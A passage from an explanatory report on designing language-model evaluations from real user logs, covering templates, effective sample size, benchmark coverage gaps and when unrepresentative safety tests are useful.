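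Other tests built from logs have a similar bias. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the benchmark RealClawBench recreates 281 real tasks for coding agents but can include only tasks that a program can check. K-Bench instead keeps requests without recreating them and leaves all the scoring to judges. This preserves the mix of requests but makes the results depend on the judges' accuracy. WildBench also draws on real conversations but deliberately selects difficult ones. Its prompts average 499 tokens, compared with 92 in MT-Bench, an older benchmark, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025).

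A tester can also make templates from logs by grouping similar requests, turning the parts that vary into slots, recording how often each value occurs, and writing a rule for the answer. This is easy with some logs because they already contain prompts made from templates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations, includes large groups of nearly identical prompts that programs sent automatically. From these prompts, the tester can recover the template that the programs fill in.

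That study used WildChat to choose training examples and kept at most five prompts with the same opening. The limit makes the examples more varied, but a tester who did the same would lose the prompt frequencies needed for an operational profile.

People also write variations of their own prompts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traced how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. When it could identify the earlier version of a prompt, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. A tester who looked only within single conversations would miss most of these variations.

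No single log represents all users. WildChat's prompts are on average about ten times as long as those in Search Arena, which collects prompts sent to chatbots that search the web, according to *Search Arena* (2025). WildChat also covers only April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), and people may ask the models of late 2026 for very different things. An operational profile is most reliable when it comes from recent users of the same product.

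When templates stand in for a wider range of traffic, adding templates is usually more useful than adding instances, because a model tends to do similarly on all instances of one template. Kaur gives the standard correction for such groups. If $n$ is the total number of instances, $m$ is the number per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template, the effective sample size is

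$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between instances of the same template is 0.3, 100 templates with 50 instances each are equivalent to about 318 independent questions. Using 500 instances per template, or 50,000 in total, raises this only to 332. Spreading the original 5,000 instances over 1,000 templates raises it to about 2,270. These figures assume that the templates are a random sample of what users ask, which hand-picked templates rarely are.

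In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe tests that combine real questions with little editing, questions that experts write to expose weaknesses, and generated questions that fill gaps. They acknowledge a tension between reflecting ordinary users and looking for failures. The tester can handle this by reporting results for each kind of question separately. The failure rate on a random sample of real questions estimates the failure rate in deployment, but averaging in the experts' difficult questions gives a number that depends mainly on how many of them the tester included.

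### Finding what existing benchmarks leave out

Before writing new templates, a tester can check whether existing benchmarks already cover a task. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words. A language model writes three example questions for it, the tool finds the benchmark questions closest in meaning, and another step removes those that are clearly off topic.

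Results varied widely with the programming language named in the task. When the task was to write a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the retrieved questions relevant, compared with 10% for Go. The figure was 29% for Java and 48% for Rust, even though Java is more widely used, so benchmark coverage does not simply follow popularity. A high "programming" score may therefore mostly reflect performance in Python and C++.

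These percentages are shares of the search results, so they do not show how many relevant questions exist. The judge was also only roughly accurate. Ten people who work on language technology rated the relevance of questions for 71 tasks, and their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with the judge's (0.15 to 0.50). On one set of tasks, the judge's relevance ratings averaged 0.88 and the people's averaged 0.58. The tool is therefore better for finding likely gaps than for measuring coverage, and the user still has to read the questions.

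BenchBrowser also doesn't show how often users ask for each task. A tester could take a random sample of real requests, search for each one instead of searching for invented tasks, and count how many have a close match. That would estimate $C$, as long as people checked the matches.

### Does a template failure carry over to natural wording?

Even if templates cover users' tasks at the right frequency, the results may not hold for users' own questions if the model responds differently to the templates' wording. The studies of generated questions, coding sessions and safety prompts measure differences between inputs or scores, but none tests whether a model that fails in a region found with templates also fails there on real users' questions.

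Some indirect evidence suggests that a matching topic is not enough. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on existing benchmarks and on other questions BenchBrowser found for the same tasks. Some models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism fell almost to the bottom on related passage-completion questions. Differences in format or scoring could explain this, so it doesn't show that the models' knowledge varied, but it does mean that a failure on one kind of question is weak evidence of a failure on another.

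The problem extends beyond templates. In the critical review *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that few benchmarks come with evidence that high scores correlate with good performance on useful tasks. He cites interviews with 19 analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most of them doubted that the scores were relevant to real work.

A tester can check whether a suspected failure region affects the questions users send. If a model often fails the egg template at a capacity of 17, the tester could collect from user logs 50 packing questions that contain the number 17 and 50 similar ones that don't. A much higher failure rate on the first group would suggest that the weakness affects real questions too. If both groups had the same low rate, the failure would probably depend on the template's wording. If the logs contain too few such questions,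 people who haven't seen the template could write them.

### The case for unrepresentative tests

A test that matches real use is the right way to estimate a failure rate, but it is inefficient for finding rare, serious failures. Suppose one question in 10,000 asks about a dangerous combination of medicines, and the model gets half of them wrong. A random sample of 1,000 real questions has a 90% chance of containing no such question, but across a million questions the model would give about 50 dangerous answers. A tester who writes 100 questions on the subject would discover the problem almost immediately.

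Past frequencies also predict attackers' behavior poorly. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes a model give harmful instructions, they can send it repeatedly, however rare it was before. For this kind of failure, whether an attacker can find the weak cell matters more than how often ordinary users reach it.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to safety testing. The benchmark uses prompts designed to produce dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. It gives each system an overall grade and reports results for each category, because different products face different hazards.

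An unrepresentative test can be useful for many deployments if it reports results separately for each kind of question. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 5% of health questions of the kind tested. These questions add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate of a product where they make up 1% of traffic, and 1 point where they make up 20%. Each developer can do this calculation with their own traffic, but not if the test reports only a single average across all questions.
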